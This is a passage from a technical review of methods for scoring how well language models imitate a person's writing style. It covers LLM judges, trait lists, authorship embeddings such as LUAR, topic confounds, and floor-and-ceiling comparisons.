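*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) compares DITTO with a method that needs no fine-tuning, using the same authors and the same training and test texts. A language model reads the author's seven training texts and proposes up to ten statements about the author, such as that they use informal greetings. Another model then uses this list to write in the author's style.

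The judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in the main test it received the list instead of any writing by the author. HyPerAlign beat DITTO in more than 90% of comparisons on CMCC for three of the five writing models in the table below. But an output could win by following the list closely, even if the list described the author poorly, and DITTO's model had never received the list. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge that their outputs are "optimized for the evaluation criteria".

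They therefore repeated the test with the author's training texts in place of the list. The table shows how often HyPerAlign beat DITTO, averaged over the ten authors in each corpus.

| Model that wrote the text | CMCC, judge given the list | CMCC, judge given author's texts | CCAT, judge given the list | CCAT, judge given author's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 53% | 55% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 79% | 75% | 28% |
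| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 49% | 54% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 74% | 79% | 45% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 58% | 67% | 16% |

GPT-4 went from a near-perfect record on CMCC to roughly a tie with DITTO, and on CCAT it lost to DITTO for every journalist. Among the writing models, GPT-4 fell from first to fourth on CMCC, while DeepSeek's model rose from last to first on CCAT. The Mistral row is the most direct comparison of the two methods, because both use Mistral 7B. With the author's texts as the reference, HyPerAlign was slightly ahead of DITTO on CMCC and far behind it on CCAT.

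However, this control may be unfair to HyPerAlign, because DITTO had trained on the same texts that the judge saw. When Jung and An showed their judges the comments that an adapter had trained on, the judges' preference for the right person's adapter rose from 63.4% to 75.4%. Copying wasn't the only reason, since on one of their verification models, an adapter that reproduced its training texts in only 1.7% of cases gained about as much as one that did so in 95.5%. Models that had only received the reference texts in a prompt showed no detectable gain on two English scorers.

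An advantage of about 12 points wouldn't explain GPT-4's 9% on CCAT, but it could turn the near-tie on CMCC into a win for HyPerAlign. The effect may differ in size for DITTO, and with 32 training texts, Jung and An didn't detect it. A tester can avoid the question by giving the judge texts by the author that none of the methods have used, as Shaikh and colleagues did.

### Why a trait list can reward caricature

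A trait list can reward the kind of email Mistral 7B wrote in an example from Gârbacea and Tan. One person's sample emails were short and playful, with phrases like "EYE SCREAM" and "friggin hot". The list mentioned slang, exclamation marks, humour and conciseness. Asked to invite friends to Thanksgiving dinner, the model wrote more than 150 words, including "peeps", "y'all" and "holler at me", although no sample was longer than about 60 words. It also copied the line "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!" from a sample about an ice cream social.

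For this person, Mistral's outputs won every comparison with DITTO when the judge had the list, but 47.5% when the judge had the person's emails. The email followed most of the list but still read like an exaggerated version of the author.

Sawant found the same problem with a judge that didn't share a list with the writing model. The PersonalBench judge drew its five style traits from ten of the blogger's posts, and the trait score was the fraction of those traits it found in a new text. In profile extraction, one of the methods tested, a different language model read some of the blogger's posts and wrote a style profile to guide the imitation.

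| Text | Share of traits present | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation from a style profile | 0.542 | 0.502 |
| Imitation from five sample posts | 0.433 | 0.508 |
| Output with no information about the author | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| The blogger's own posts | 0.427 | 0.756 |
| Another blogger's posts | 0.390 | 0.626 |

The profile method's text got a higher trait score for similarity to the blogger than the blogger's own writing did. It had no such advantage when scored with LUAR. Sawant's explanation is that both the judge and the profile method have a language model read the posts and pick out the features that stand out to it. The two models came from different developers, so this circularity can arise without a judge favouring its own text.

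Real authors may score poorly because they don't display every habit in every post. Someone known for rhetorical questions will write plenty of posts without one, while a model told to use them will do so every time. A judge that checks only whether a trait is present can't penalise this overuse. It would be fairer to compare how often the trait appears in the author's real texts and in the imitations.

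The last two rows of the table are perhaps more damaging. The traits were present in 43% of cases for the right blogger and 39% for a different one, so they barely described the individual. They were also unstable. When Sawant repeated the extraction three times for each of ten bloggers, the average overlap between the lists was only 0.22, using this measure:

overlap = traits on both lists / distinct traits on either list

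Two lists of five traits that share two have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25, so typically fewer than two of the five traits came up again. (If the count treated two wordings of the same trait as different, the true overlap would be higher.) A method's score could therefore change because the judge picked different traits, even if the writing stayed the same.

Asking the judge directly whether the same person could have written two texts worked better. The judge accepted only 30% of the blogger's own posts, but it accepted just 7% of other bloggers' posts, so its answers did depend on authorship. It accepted 22% of outputs generated without information about the blogger, which may partly reflect shared content, even though the judge was told to ignore topic. The method with the highest acceptance rate, 36%, gave the model samples by the blogger and by other people whose style it should avoid.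 That rate is higher than the one for the blogger's own posts, but the margin of error is 8 points.

### Asking the judge to name the author

A tester can also ask the judge who wrote an imitation and measure attribution accuracy instead of a win rate. Early work gave the judge a short list of candidates. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo chose between ten bloggers. It was right for 11 of 30 posts with a basic prompt, and telling it to ignore topic made no difference. When the prompt listed features to look for, such as punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings, it was right for 26 of 30. The sample is small, but a gap this large suggests that a tester should choose the judge's prompt by testing it on human text before scoring imitations.

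Newer models can often do without the list. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the 15,136 peer reviews in the full set that Desai and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

Open-ended naming is useful for testing imitation because the model could name almost anyone, so its chance of naming the target by luck is close to zero. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence that something in the text points to that person. In a comparison of two outputs, either one would win half the time by luck. The model's confidence is also useful. On recent public texts, when Fable 5.2 reported confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

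To attribute a text, a language model must already be familiar with its author. Desai and colleagues measured familiarity by giving a model only a name or username and asking it to rate how familiar it was with the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of reviews by people it rated 3, and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the writer of 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the forum over the past year, but 2% of those by people with none.

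Running the model again doesn't help much with identifying unfamiliar users. Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It named the author correctly in all five runs for 93% of comments by the most familiar users and 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users. More reasoning raised accuracy by about 36 points for slightly familiar users, but even at the highest setting the model named only 8% of unfamiliar users.

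### Recognising imitations of known writers

The same limit appeared in the test described in the first section, where Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 name the Reddit user that each of its own imitations was meant to sound like. The table shows how many users it named from at least one imitation.

| | Could identify the user from real comments | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the user as familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
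| Did not | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

A familiarity rating alone wasn't enough to choose authors for the test. The model rated 219 users as familiar but couldn't identify them from their real comments, and it recognised its imitations of only 4% of them. It may have had information about these people but not about how they write, or the rating may have been wrong. Checking whether the model can identify an author's real comments is therefore a better way to decide whether to include that author.

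The 45% is hard to interpret as a measure of how faithful the imitations are. Opus 5.5 could already identify these 166 users from their real comments, so its imitations lost some of the evidence that real comments contain. But using the same model to write the imitations and identify the users probably raised the score, and a different scorer would remove much of that advantage.

The zero is even less informative, because a scorer that can't recognise the person's writing has almost no chance of naming them, however good the imitation is. Open-ended naming therefore won't work for most people who might want a personalised model, since they haven't published enough for a model to recognise them. It would also be a poor fit for the CMCC students, whose writing is probably rare in training data. Giving the scorer samples of the person's writing would help, but the scorer would then be doing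 ordinary attribution or verification.

When a writer is well known, the model that writes the imitation is probably familiar with their work too, so the samples in the prompt might contribute little to a high score. A tester could generate one set of imitations from the name alone and another from the name and samples, then have a model from another developer score both. Desai and colleagues found that one model's familiarity ratings predict another's accuracy, so the second model would probably be familiar with many of the same writers. If the imitations generated with samples scored higher, the difference would be evidence of what the samples added.

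## Separating style from topic

A language model can get a high attribution score by writing about a person's usual subject in its own style. Suppose a tester trains a linear classifier on articles by two reporters at a newspaper, one who covers banks and one who covers cars. The classifier learns to associate "loan" and "deposits" with the bank reporter and "engine" and "dealers" with the car reporter. It also learns some stylistic differences, such as the bank reporter's frequent use of semicolons.

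In this invented case, an article's subject changes the score by 3 points, while its style changes the score by at most 0.6. If the total score is positive, the classifier attributes the article to the bank reporter.

| Text | Subject | Style | Total | Predicted author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank story in the bank reporter's style | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.6 | Bank reporter |
| Bank story in the model's own style | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 | Bank reporter |
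| Bank story in the car reporter's style | +3.0 | −0.6 | +2.4 | Bank reporter |
| Car story in the bank reporter's style | −3.0 | +0.6 | −2.4 | Car reporter |

If the prompts are summaries of real articles, every imitation of the bank reporter will be about banks, so the model will pass the test every time, even if it writes like the car reporter. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a good imitation on a new subject fails. If both reporters had covered the same story, the result would depend on style alone.

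### Changing the style and keeping the topic

To find out how much a real scorer depends on topic, a tester can change the style of human texts, keep their content, and check whether the scorer still names the author. The rewriting experiment by Malik and Awan did this. They call the loss of accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate, an idiolect being one person's way of using language:

erasure rate = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewritten texts

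Heavy rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on blogs and 52.5 on Enron emails. It cut accuracy on Reuters news by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant. LUAR had been about equally accurate on the original emails and news articles, so its starting accuracy can't explain why its accuracy fell so much more on the emails.

The assistant changed the style of the news articles enough that the stylometric classifier lost accuracy on them, and attribution from function words alone became substantially less accurate. LUAR was therefore probably relying on the journalists' beats. This case is very similar to that of the bank story in the model's own style.

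The news result comes from only 100 articles, so it doesn't rule out a small effect. If a dozen articles had switched between right and wrong, for example, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points, which is still far less than the loss on email.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash also caused losses of 52 to 61 points on blogs and email, so the losses weren't limited to the small model that did most of the rewriting. A conventional grammar corrector lowered LUAR's score by 15 points, which suggests that LUAR identifies people partly by their mistakes.

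*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes an earlier version of this test, which used a paraphrasing model. It compares an authorship embedding of LUAR's design with SBERT, which represents meaning, using the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right author in the ranking. A score of 1 means the right author always came first.

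| Texts | Authorship embedding, before → after | SBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 → 0.026 | 0.043 → 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 → 0.025 | 0.165 → 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 → 0.139 | 0.203 → 0.167 |

On Reddit, paraphrasing removed all of the authorship embedding's advantage over SBERT. The embedding kept more of its score on fan fiction, probably because characters' names survive paraphrasing. About 35% of the nouns in the fan fiction were proper nouns, compared with 22% on Reddit. The researchers found almost no correlation between how well a paraphrase kept the meaning and how far the right author fell in the ranking, which suggests that loss of meaning didn't cause the lower scores.

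### Shuffling the words

Another test puts all the words of a text in random order. Malik and Awan tried this on LUAR and on MiniLM, a small embedding that represents meaning. MiniLM's attribution accuracy fell only from 0.385 to 0.360, while LUAR's fell from 0.710 to 0.205. They conclude that MiniLM relies mainly on content and LUAR is much more sensitive to style, which is why they chose LUAR as their main neural scorer.

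The test is quick and needs no second model, but it can mislead in both directions. A classifier that counts function words would be exactly as accurate after shuffling, because the counts don't change, though few people would call it a measure of topic. LUAR's drop in accuracy shows that it needs words in a normal order, but it could still rely on topic. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in LUAR's training data, which alone could lower its accuracy. The rewritten news articles are better evidence of whether LUAR relies on topic, and it did well on them with little else to go on.

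### Giving a model only the topic

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model could identify a paper's authors from its topic, without the rest of the text. They used 34 papers on language technology that appeared after Claude Opus 5.5's training data ended. The model received either five keywords or the title and abstract, and had to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. In a third condition, it read the full text and named the most likely junior and senior authors. Naming any of the paper's authors counted as correct.

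| What the model read | Papers with a correct name |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% (4 of 34) |
| Title and abstract | 53% (18 of 34) |
| Full text | 76% (26 of 34) |

The first row shows that a broad description of the topic is rarely enough to identify an author. The 23-point gap between the last two rows can't be attributed to style alone, because the prompts and the content also differed. The prompts with only the topic told the model that it wasn't being asked who wrote the paper, and the full text included methods, arguments and citations. In the wider set of 120 papers, Claude Fable 5.2 named an author of 72% of those that cited the authors' own work and 42% of the rest. Abstracts also contain some of the authors' style, because the authors wrote them.

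In the same comparison on public peer reviews, the topic alone rarely identified the reviewer. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer correctly for 2% of reviews from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28% from the review itself. That improvement need not come from style, because reviewers also bring their own expertise and sometimes cite their own work. Fable 5.2 was right for 80% of the reviews with self-citations and 17% of the others.

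Rewriting gives a fairer comparison because the question stays the same. Desai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 4 Argon, revise texts to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content, then asked Opus 5.5 who wrote them.

| Texts | Named correctly before | Named correctly after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
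| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The same scorer seems to depend mostly on content for papers and much more on style for private reviews. These percentages are only rough measures of either, since a rewrite can keep some of the style or lose some of the content. Still, they suggest that a tester should run this kind of check separately on each corpus.

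### Using candidates who write about the same things

The most direct remedy is to compare people who wrote about the same topic, as the students in CMCC did, but few corpora allow this. Riddell and colleagues recommend asking writers for new texts on a fixed topic so that a scorer can't identify people by their usual topics, though they acknowledge that this is expensive.

An easier option is to choose candidates who write about the same subject. For the bank reporter, the other candidates would all be people who cover banks. This leaves fewer candidates, so chance accuracy rises. The scorer will probably also make more mistakes on real articles, because it can no longer use topic to tell the writers apart.

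Even when people write about the same topic, some of what they say identifies them. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", the same person is unlikely to have written both. The CMCC students' opinions could identify them in the same way.

### Masking words and counting function words

Masking replaces the words that carry most of the content with a blank marker. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* tests a heavy version, which masks nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and a light version, which masks only nouns. Here is an invented sentence with X as the marker:

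| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The bank quietly raised its loan rates because it had lost money. |
| Light | The X quietly raised its X X because it had lost X. |
| Heavy | The X X X its X X because it had X X. |

The researchers trained embeddings on masked texts and tested them on unmasked ones. Heavy masking removed nearly half of the words and punctuation marks in training, but usually made the rankings only slightly worse. For the embedding trained on fan fiction, masking nouns even improved the results on all three kinds of text. Masking only the proper nouns also helped, so this embedding had probably been relying on characters' names.

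These results show that an embedding can learn to identify authors without most of the content words, but an ordinary embedding may still rely on those words when it has them. Even the embeddings trained on masked text could still use the content words in the test texts. To keep topic out of the scoring, a tester should therefore mask both the training texts and the imitations.

Masking also removes style. "Quietly" might be one of the bank reporter's favourite words, and slang often consists of nouns and adjectives. Some content also remains, since a text full of "she" and "her" is probably about a woman. The researchers doubt that anyone can remove all of a document's content and keep its style.

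Counting only function words is a stricter version of the same idea, and it reduces accuracy more. In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues of finding other texts by the same author, counts of 390 function words and 69 phrases achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.43, compared with 0.78 for the best version of LUAR.

Even function words depend partly on topic, since a memoir uses "I" more often than a market report does, whoever writes it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites Mikros and Argiri, who examined several theoretically topic-neutral features and found that many were correlated with topic.

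This may help to explain why the function-word classifiers of Riddell and colleagues did so badly on short neighbourhood descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to hide their writing style, and the classifiers were right for 7.4% of them, compared with 4.8% and 9.5% of those who wrote normally. The groups were small, but disguise made no visible difference, so the poor results apparently came from the new task.

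Function words are still useful as a second measure. On the rewritten news articles, they revealed a loss of style that LUAR's score concealed.

### Embeddings that learn from same-topic contrasts

Instead of deleting content, researchers can train an embedding so that content doesn't help. Wegmann and colleagues used sets of three Reddit comments: an anchor, another comment by the same person, and a comment by someone else. Training reduces this loss:

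loss = max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + m)

Here d is the distance between two vectors and m is a constant, set to 0.5 in the main results. The loss reaches zero once the other person's comment is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than the same person's comment. If the other person's comment is on a random subject, topic is often enough to separate the two comments by this margin. The researchers therefore took the other person's comment from the same conversation as the anchor, so that matching by topic would usually pick the wrong person.

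They compared this with taking the comment from the same subreddit or at random, then tested each embedding on all three kinds of set. The table shows how often each embedding picked the right author's comment out of two.

| Other author's comment in training | Tested with random comments | Tested within a subreddit | Tested within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77% | 65% | 59% |
| Same subreddit | 72% | 70% | 68% |
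| Same conversation | 70% | 69% | 68% |

The embedding with no control for topic did best on random comments, scoring 27 points above chance, but it scored only 9 points above chance when both options came from the same conversation. Training within conversations lowered the score by 7 points on the easiest test and raised it by 9 on the hardest.

Another test made style and content compete directly. For an informal anchor sentence, the options were a formal paraphrase of it and an informal sentence about something else, with the informal sentence counted as correct. The embedding trained within conversations was right 42% of the time, compared with 24% for the one trained on random comments and 5% for the language model both had started from. Even the best of these embeddings therefore matched content more often than style. The test is hard, however, because a paraphrase shares many of the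 anchor's words.

*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in which LUAR selected the matching style only 3% of the time. This matters for verification because an imitation written from a content summary is rather like a paraphrase of the original.

Patel and colleagues also found a weakness in how Wegmann and colleagues chose their comments. Two comments by the same person may share a topic even if they come from different conversations. In one training example, the anchor and the same author's other comment both praise a Spider-Man game, while the comment by someone else complains that there is no Android version. Topic is enough to identify the same author's comment, so the embedding can learn to use it.

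StyleDistance uses pairs of sentences, written by GPT-4, that mean nearly the same but differ in one of 40 features, such as active voice, contractions or emoji. From one set of three sentences, the model learns to place two active sentences about unrelated subjects close together and a passive paraphrase of the first farther away. After training on a mixture of these sets and the Reddit comments, it chose the matching style 29% of the time. The embedding of Wegmann and colleagues scored 22% on this version of the test, which gave less weight to formality, the feature that embedding captured best. Synthetic pairs cover only features that someone thought to list, and a person's style may depend on others.

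Most corpora don't contain conversations. *AuthorMix* (2026) describes a substitute that works for books, in which an algorithm sorts passages into 50 clusters by content. Each comparison uses an anchor passage, a second passage by the same author from a different cluster, and a passage by another author from the anchor's cluster. A tester could do this with emails or news articles, though a journalist who covers only one beat may not have passages in two clusters. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) goes further and trains separate networks for style and content, on the grounds that a single network tends to mix them.

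Controlling for topic lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared embeddings on verification tests in which topic helped to varying degrees. The scores below range from 50 (chance) to 100.

| Embedding | Topic helps | Topic doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 |

Wegmann and colleagues' embedding beat LUAR by only about 4 points when topic didn't help. With a score of 65.6, it would still be unreliable on a single imitation, so a tester would need to average over many texts by each author.

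### A zero-shot control

A zero-shot control keeps the same scorer and candidates, unlike the remedies so far. The model also writes imitations without seeing samples of the person's writing, and their score serves as a baseline. If the bank reporter's imitations score 90% with samples and 88% without, the model can get almost all of that score from the summary alone. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern on news, and suggest that journalists' distinct topics explain the high scores there.

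This control takes little work and can be used with any scorer, but it removes only the topic that comes from the prompt. The model can still copy topical words from the samples, such as "regulators" or "credit ratings".

To check whether topic explains a high score, the tester could add a condition in which the model receives the same summary with five articles by a different reporter who covers banks. Those samples supply similar vocabulary but another writer's style. If imitations based on the target's own samples still score higher, topic is a less likely explanation. This requires a third set of imitations and a corpus that includes two people who cover the same beat.

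### Whether content is part of a person's voice

Content, which this section has so far treated as a nuisance, can also help identify an author. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* concedes that content features can be "perfectly legitimate discriminators of authorship", for example when someone discusses only a few subjects on a forum. Readers also recognize writers by what they say. Suppose two columnists both oppose a new bank charge. One works out what it would cost a pensioner each year, and the other describes an argument with a cashier. Their regular readers could probably tell who wrote each column from a plain summary of it.

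In the rewriting experiment by Desai and colleagues, 34 stories were by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. It named the author of 32 of them before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Much of what identified these writers must have survived the change of wording. In fiction that probably means plots, characters and themes, which a scorer that ignored all content would miss.

The boundary between style and topic is also hard to draw. Patel and colleagues include humour, sarcasm and positive sentiment among their 40 features of style, and admit that some features are not clearly separate from content. For example, it is difficult to make a sentence sarcastic without changing what it says.

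A model shouldn't get credit for content that the tester supplied. If the prompt includes a summary saying that the columnist works out the cost for a pensioner, the imitation will do the same, whether or not the model has learned anything about the columnist. If the prompt says only "write a column opposing the new bank charge" and the model chooses to work out the cost for a pensioner, that could be good evidence that it has learned how this person argues. It is therefore more useful to separate content that the prompt provides from content that the model chooses than to separate content from style.

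### Matching the treatment to the purpose

When an assistant turns a user's notes into finished emails, the user has already decided what to say, so the test loses little by ignoring content. It should use full summaries and remove as much topic as possible, by using candidate authors who write about the same things or a topic-controlled embedding.

A tool that drafts blog posts from a one-line request has to choose examples and arguments as well as words. Masking would hide many of those choices, so it makes more sense to keep an ordinary scorer such as LUAR, write short prompts, and compare the target with other people who write about the same subjects. The zero-shot control then shows how well the model could have scored from the request alone.

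A good imitation of someone's style on an unfamiliar subject can fail an attribution test because of its topic, as in the car story by the bank reporter. An ordinary attribution model is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a language model can continue a person's style on new subjects. A topic-controlled embedding is better, provided it can recognise the author's real writing on such subjects.

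Someone assessing the risk of impersonation should score content as well as style. A fraudster who imitates a company's finance director will write about invoices and mention the right colleagues, and the recipient will judge the whole message. Removing topic from the scoring would make such an attack look less convincing than it is.

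## Reading the score against a floor and a ceiling

A closed-set scorer always picks from a fixed list of authors. Given a soup recipe, the news classifier of Wang and colleagues would still return a top five from its 50 journalists. So when a language model's text resembles nobody on the list, it will sometimes count as a successful imitation by luck.

That luck may be spread very unevenly across bloggers. Suppose a model always writes in the same bland style, and the scorer ranks the same five bloggers highest for every text. With 100 bloggers and an equal number of texts imitating each, the average top-5 accuracy is 5%, the same as chance. But the accuracy is 100% for those five bloggers and 0% for the other 95, so a test on only one of the five would make the model look like a perfect imitator.

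Scores for human texts provide a ceiling and a floor for judging an imitation. The ceiling is the score that the target author's own texts receive, so an imitation that reaches it is as recognisable as the author's own writing. The floor is the score that a different person's texts receive when compared with the target author's, so an imitation at that level is no closer to the author than a stranger's writing is.

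The imitation, the floor and the ceiling need the same scorer and the same amount of text. In Sawant's PersonalBench, the average LUAR similarity between different bloggers was 0.398 for single posts and 0.626 for sets of five. An imitation with a similarity of 0.5 would be above the single-post floor and well below the five-post floor.

The floor for top-5 accuracy follows from the ceiling, because the scorer lists exactly five people per text. On blogs, the real author takes one of the five places 95.5% of the time. That leaves an average of 4.045 places to divide among the other 99 bloggers, so the floor is 4.1%. The same calculation gives a floor of 8.3% on news.

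GPT-4o's news articles scored 83.9%, ten times the floor, even though the model had no samples of the journalist's writing or other information about their style. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4o wrote about the same subject as the target journalist, while the other journalists mostly wrote about different ones. A better floor would come from someone else writing about the same subject, but few corpora other than CMCC contain such texts.

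### The share of the gap closed

Without a floor of that kind, a tester can use the zero-shot score as the starting point and measure how far the samples moved the model towards the ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (few-shot score − zero-shot score) / (human score − zero-shot score)

A share of 0 means that the samples didn't help, and a share of 1 means that the scorer recognised the imitations as often as the real texts. Wang and colleagues don't report this measure. The shares here are new calculations from their published top-5 accuracies, starting with GPT-4o:

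- News: (86.64 − 83.88) / (94.9 − 83.88) = 0.25
- Email: (59.65 − 28.62) / (79.8 − 28.62) = 0.61
- Blogs: (39.39 − 17.22) / (95.5 − 17.22) = 0.28
- Reddit: (27.12 − 18.77) / (89.7 − 18.77) = 0.12

News has the highest raw score but only the third-largest share, because most of GPT-4o's success there came without any samples.

The table repeats the calculation for the other three models that the researchers tested both ways.

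| Corpus | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Email | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Blogs | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Reddit | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

### Weaknesses of the measure

The shares for news range from 0.17 to 0.81, although the few-shot scores behind them differ by only 6 points. The zero-shot score was only 7 to 11 points below the ceiling, so small changes in accuracy change the share a lot.

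Sampling error alone could change the share a lot. If the 2,500 test articles were independent, the margin of error on GPT-4o's gain of 2.76 points would be about 2 points, and its share of the gap could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.43. On email, a similar margin changes the share by only about 0.04. A tester should therefore report the three scores as well as the share, and perhaps leave out the share when the gap is small.

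Copied names and sign-offs can also raise the share, which could explain part of the 0.61 on email.

Top-5 accuracy records only whether the right author is in the top five, so a share of 0.61 doesn't mean that the model reproduced 61% of someone's style. If a model's samples moved the right author from 60th place to sixth on every text, its share would be 0, while a much smaller move from sixth to fifth would count as complete success.

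A share above 1 suggests a problem with the scorer, because an imitation can't be more faithful to a writer than the writer's own work. The PersonalBench imitations that beat the blogger's own posts on the judge's trait score have a share of (0.542 − 0.384) / (0.427 − 0.384), or 3.7.

Studies of rewriting use similar measures. *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* defines two percentages, both based on distances between style embeddings. "Away" is how far a rewritten text has moved from its original author, as a percentage of the distance between the original and target authors. "Towards" is how far it has moved towards the target author, as a percentage of the furthest it could have moved.

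*AuthorMix* shows why a tester might want to measure both movement away from the original author's style and movement towards the target's. When a language model paraphrased texts into neutral prose, the paraphrases scored 0.91 for moving away from the original author and 0.01 for moving towards any of the targets. A test that measured only the loss of the old style would have counted this as a success.

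### Below the floor but still distinguishable

Sawant's main result is that imitations can fall below the floor and still differ depending on whom they imitate. The April and August 2026 papers that report it are versions of one study with the same main figures, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Four methods each produced five posts for each of 50 bloggers, and LUAR compared each set of five with five of the blogger's real posts. The average similarity was 0.484 for the method that had no information about the blogger, and between 0.494 and 0.508 for the three that used the blogger's writing. Real posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626 (the floor), and real posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 (the ceiling). The margin of error for each method was about 0.02, so chance could explain the differences between methods but not how far they all fell below the floor.

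Giving the model five sample posts closed 9% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the ceiling, but the imitations were still further from the blogger than another blogger's posts were. Without that second comparison, which sets the floor, the 9% could look like a small success.

Even so, LUAR usually rated two imitations of the same blogger as more similar than two imitations of different bloggers. The probability that it did so for randomly chosen pairs, called the AUC, was 0.918, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

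Both results can be true if the imitations share a strong style of their own. For example, if an actor with a heavy French accent does impressions of 50 English politicians, listeners might easily tell the impressions apart, even though each one sounds more like the actor than like any politician.

Ana and Ben, the invented authors from the section on attribution models, provide a numerical example of this. The imitation of Ana had the vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.9), where the third number stands for the habits of language models. Suppose a second imitation of Ana has the vector (0.45, 0.15, 0.9) and an imitation of Ben has (0.2, 0.4, 0.9).

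| Pair | Similarity in the example | Average in PersonalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Two imitations of the same person | 0.998 | 0.932 |
| Imitations of two different people | 0.960 | 0.858 |
| Real writing by two different people | 0.60 | 0.626 |
| An imitation and its target's real writing | 0.44 | 0.497 |
| An imitation and someone else's real writing | 0.31 | 0.459 |

The large third number makes all the imitations similar to each other and unlike any human text, but the first two numbers still vary enough with the target to tell the imitations apart.

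A tester could remove the shared part by subtracting the average imitation from each imitation and the average human profile from each profile. In the example, what remains of Ana's imitation points exactly towards Ana, but the real data would probably be much less tidy. An imitation was more similar to its target than to another blogger only about 63% of the time, so the samples seem to have moved the text slightly, in roughly the right direction.

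Calculating the AUC for only the posts written without samples would show how much the topics in the prompts contributed to the 0.918.

### The model's own style

It isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from missing the blogger's style and how much from adding the model's. Sawant argues that LUAR does more than detect machine-written text, since it can separate imitations of different people and texts by different language models. Similarity was 0.918 between Qwen 3 texts, 0.839 between GLM-4 texts, and 0.753 across the two models. These are good reasons to think that LUAR measures more than machine origin, but machine origin could still have a considerable effect on the score.

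The models wrote two or three paragraphs in response to a summary, while the bloggers wrote whatever they liked. Sawant acknowledges that this difference in format may have widened the gap. Asking people to write posts from the same summaries would give a fairer floor.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) provides some evidence, though not from an imitation test, that a model's style can survive even when the target author tries to remove it. People edited a language model's text to make it sound like them. On LUAR, the editing brought the text closer to their unassisted writing, but the result was still more similar to the model's writing than to their own.

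Part of that style may be a lack of repetition. Gupta and Ishihara measured how much the three-word sequences in each new review overlapped with those in the samples. The highest overlap averaged 0.330 between reviews by the same person and about 0.15 for GPT 5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 11 to 17 whole sentences across 100 customers, while the customers repeated 58 of their own. Copying is a known problem in these tests, but people have favourite phrases, and an imitation that never uses them also misses part of how the person writes.

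Classifiers may also pick up trivial signs of a language model, such as the shape of its apostrophes. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart by their words. The list of most useful words includes "don't", "I've" and "it's" twice each, probably because the classifiers treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. A tester should standardise such characters before scoring, unless they are part of the author's style.

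PersonalBench is also limited in scope. One researcher ran compressed versions of two mid-sized models on a single Mac, using blog posts from 2004 or earlier. The second model, GLM-4, imitated only ten bloggers. The methods tested on it scored between 0.417 and 0.576, all below the floor, but these scores varied much more than Qwen's.

The two papers also differ on a detail of the few-shot method. The April version describes showing the model five posts without telling it to copy the style, while the August version describes explicitly telling it to match the author. Both report a score of 0.508, so it is hard to accept the August paper's conclusion that stronger instructions wouldn't help.

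Larger models may do better. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, the floor was a distance of 0.371 and the ceiling was 0.197. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.300, which is 41% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, or 30% if the ceiling is instead 0.131, the distance between the selected customers' own reviews. Much of that progress came from copied sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.377, almost exactly at the floor, without copying more than people do. This is perhaps the more encouraging result, though its imitations were only about as close to the target as a stranger's reviews.

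### Forensic verification

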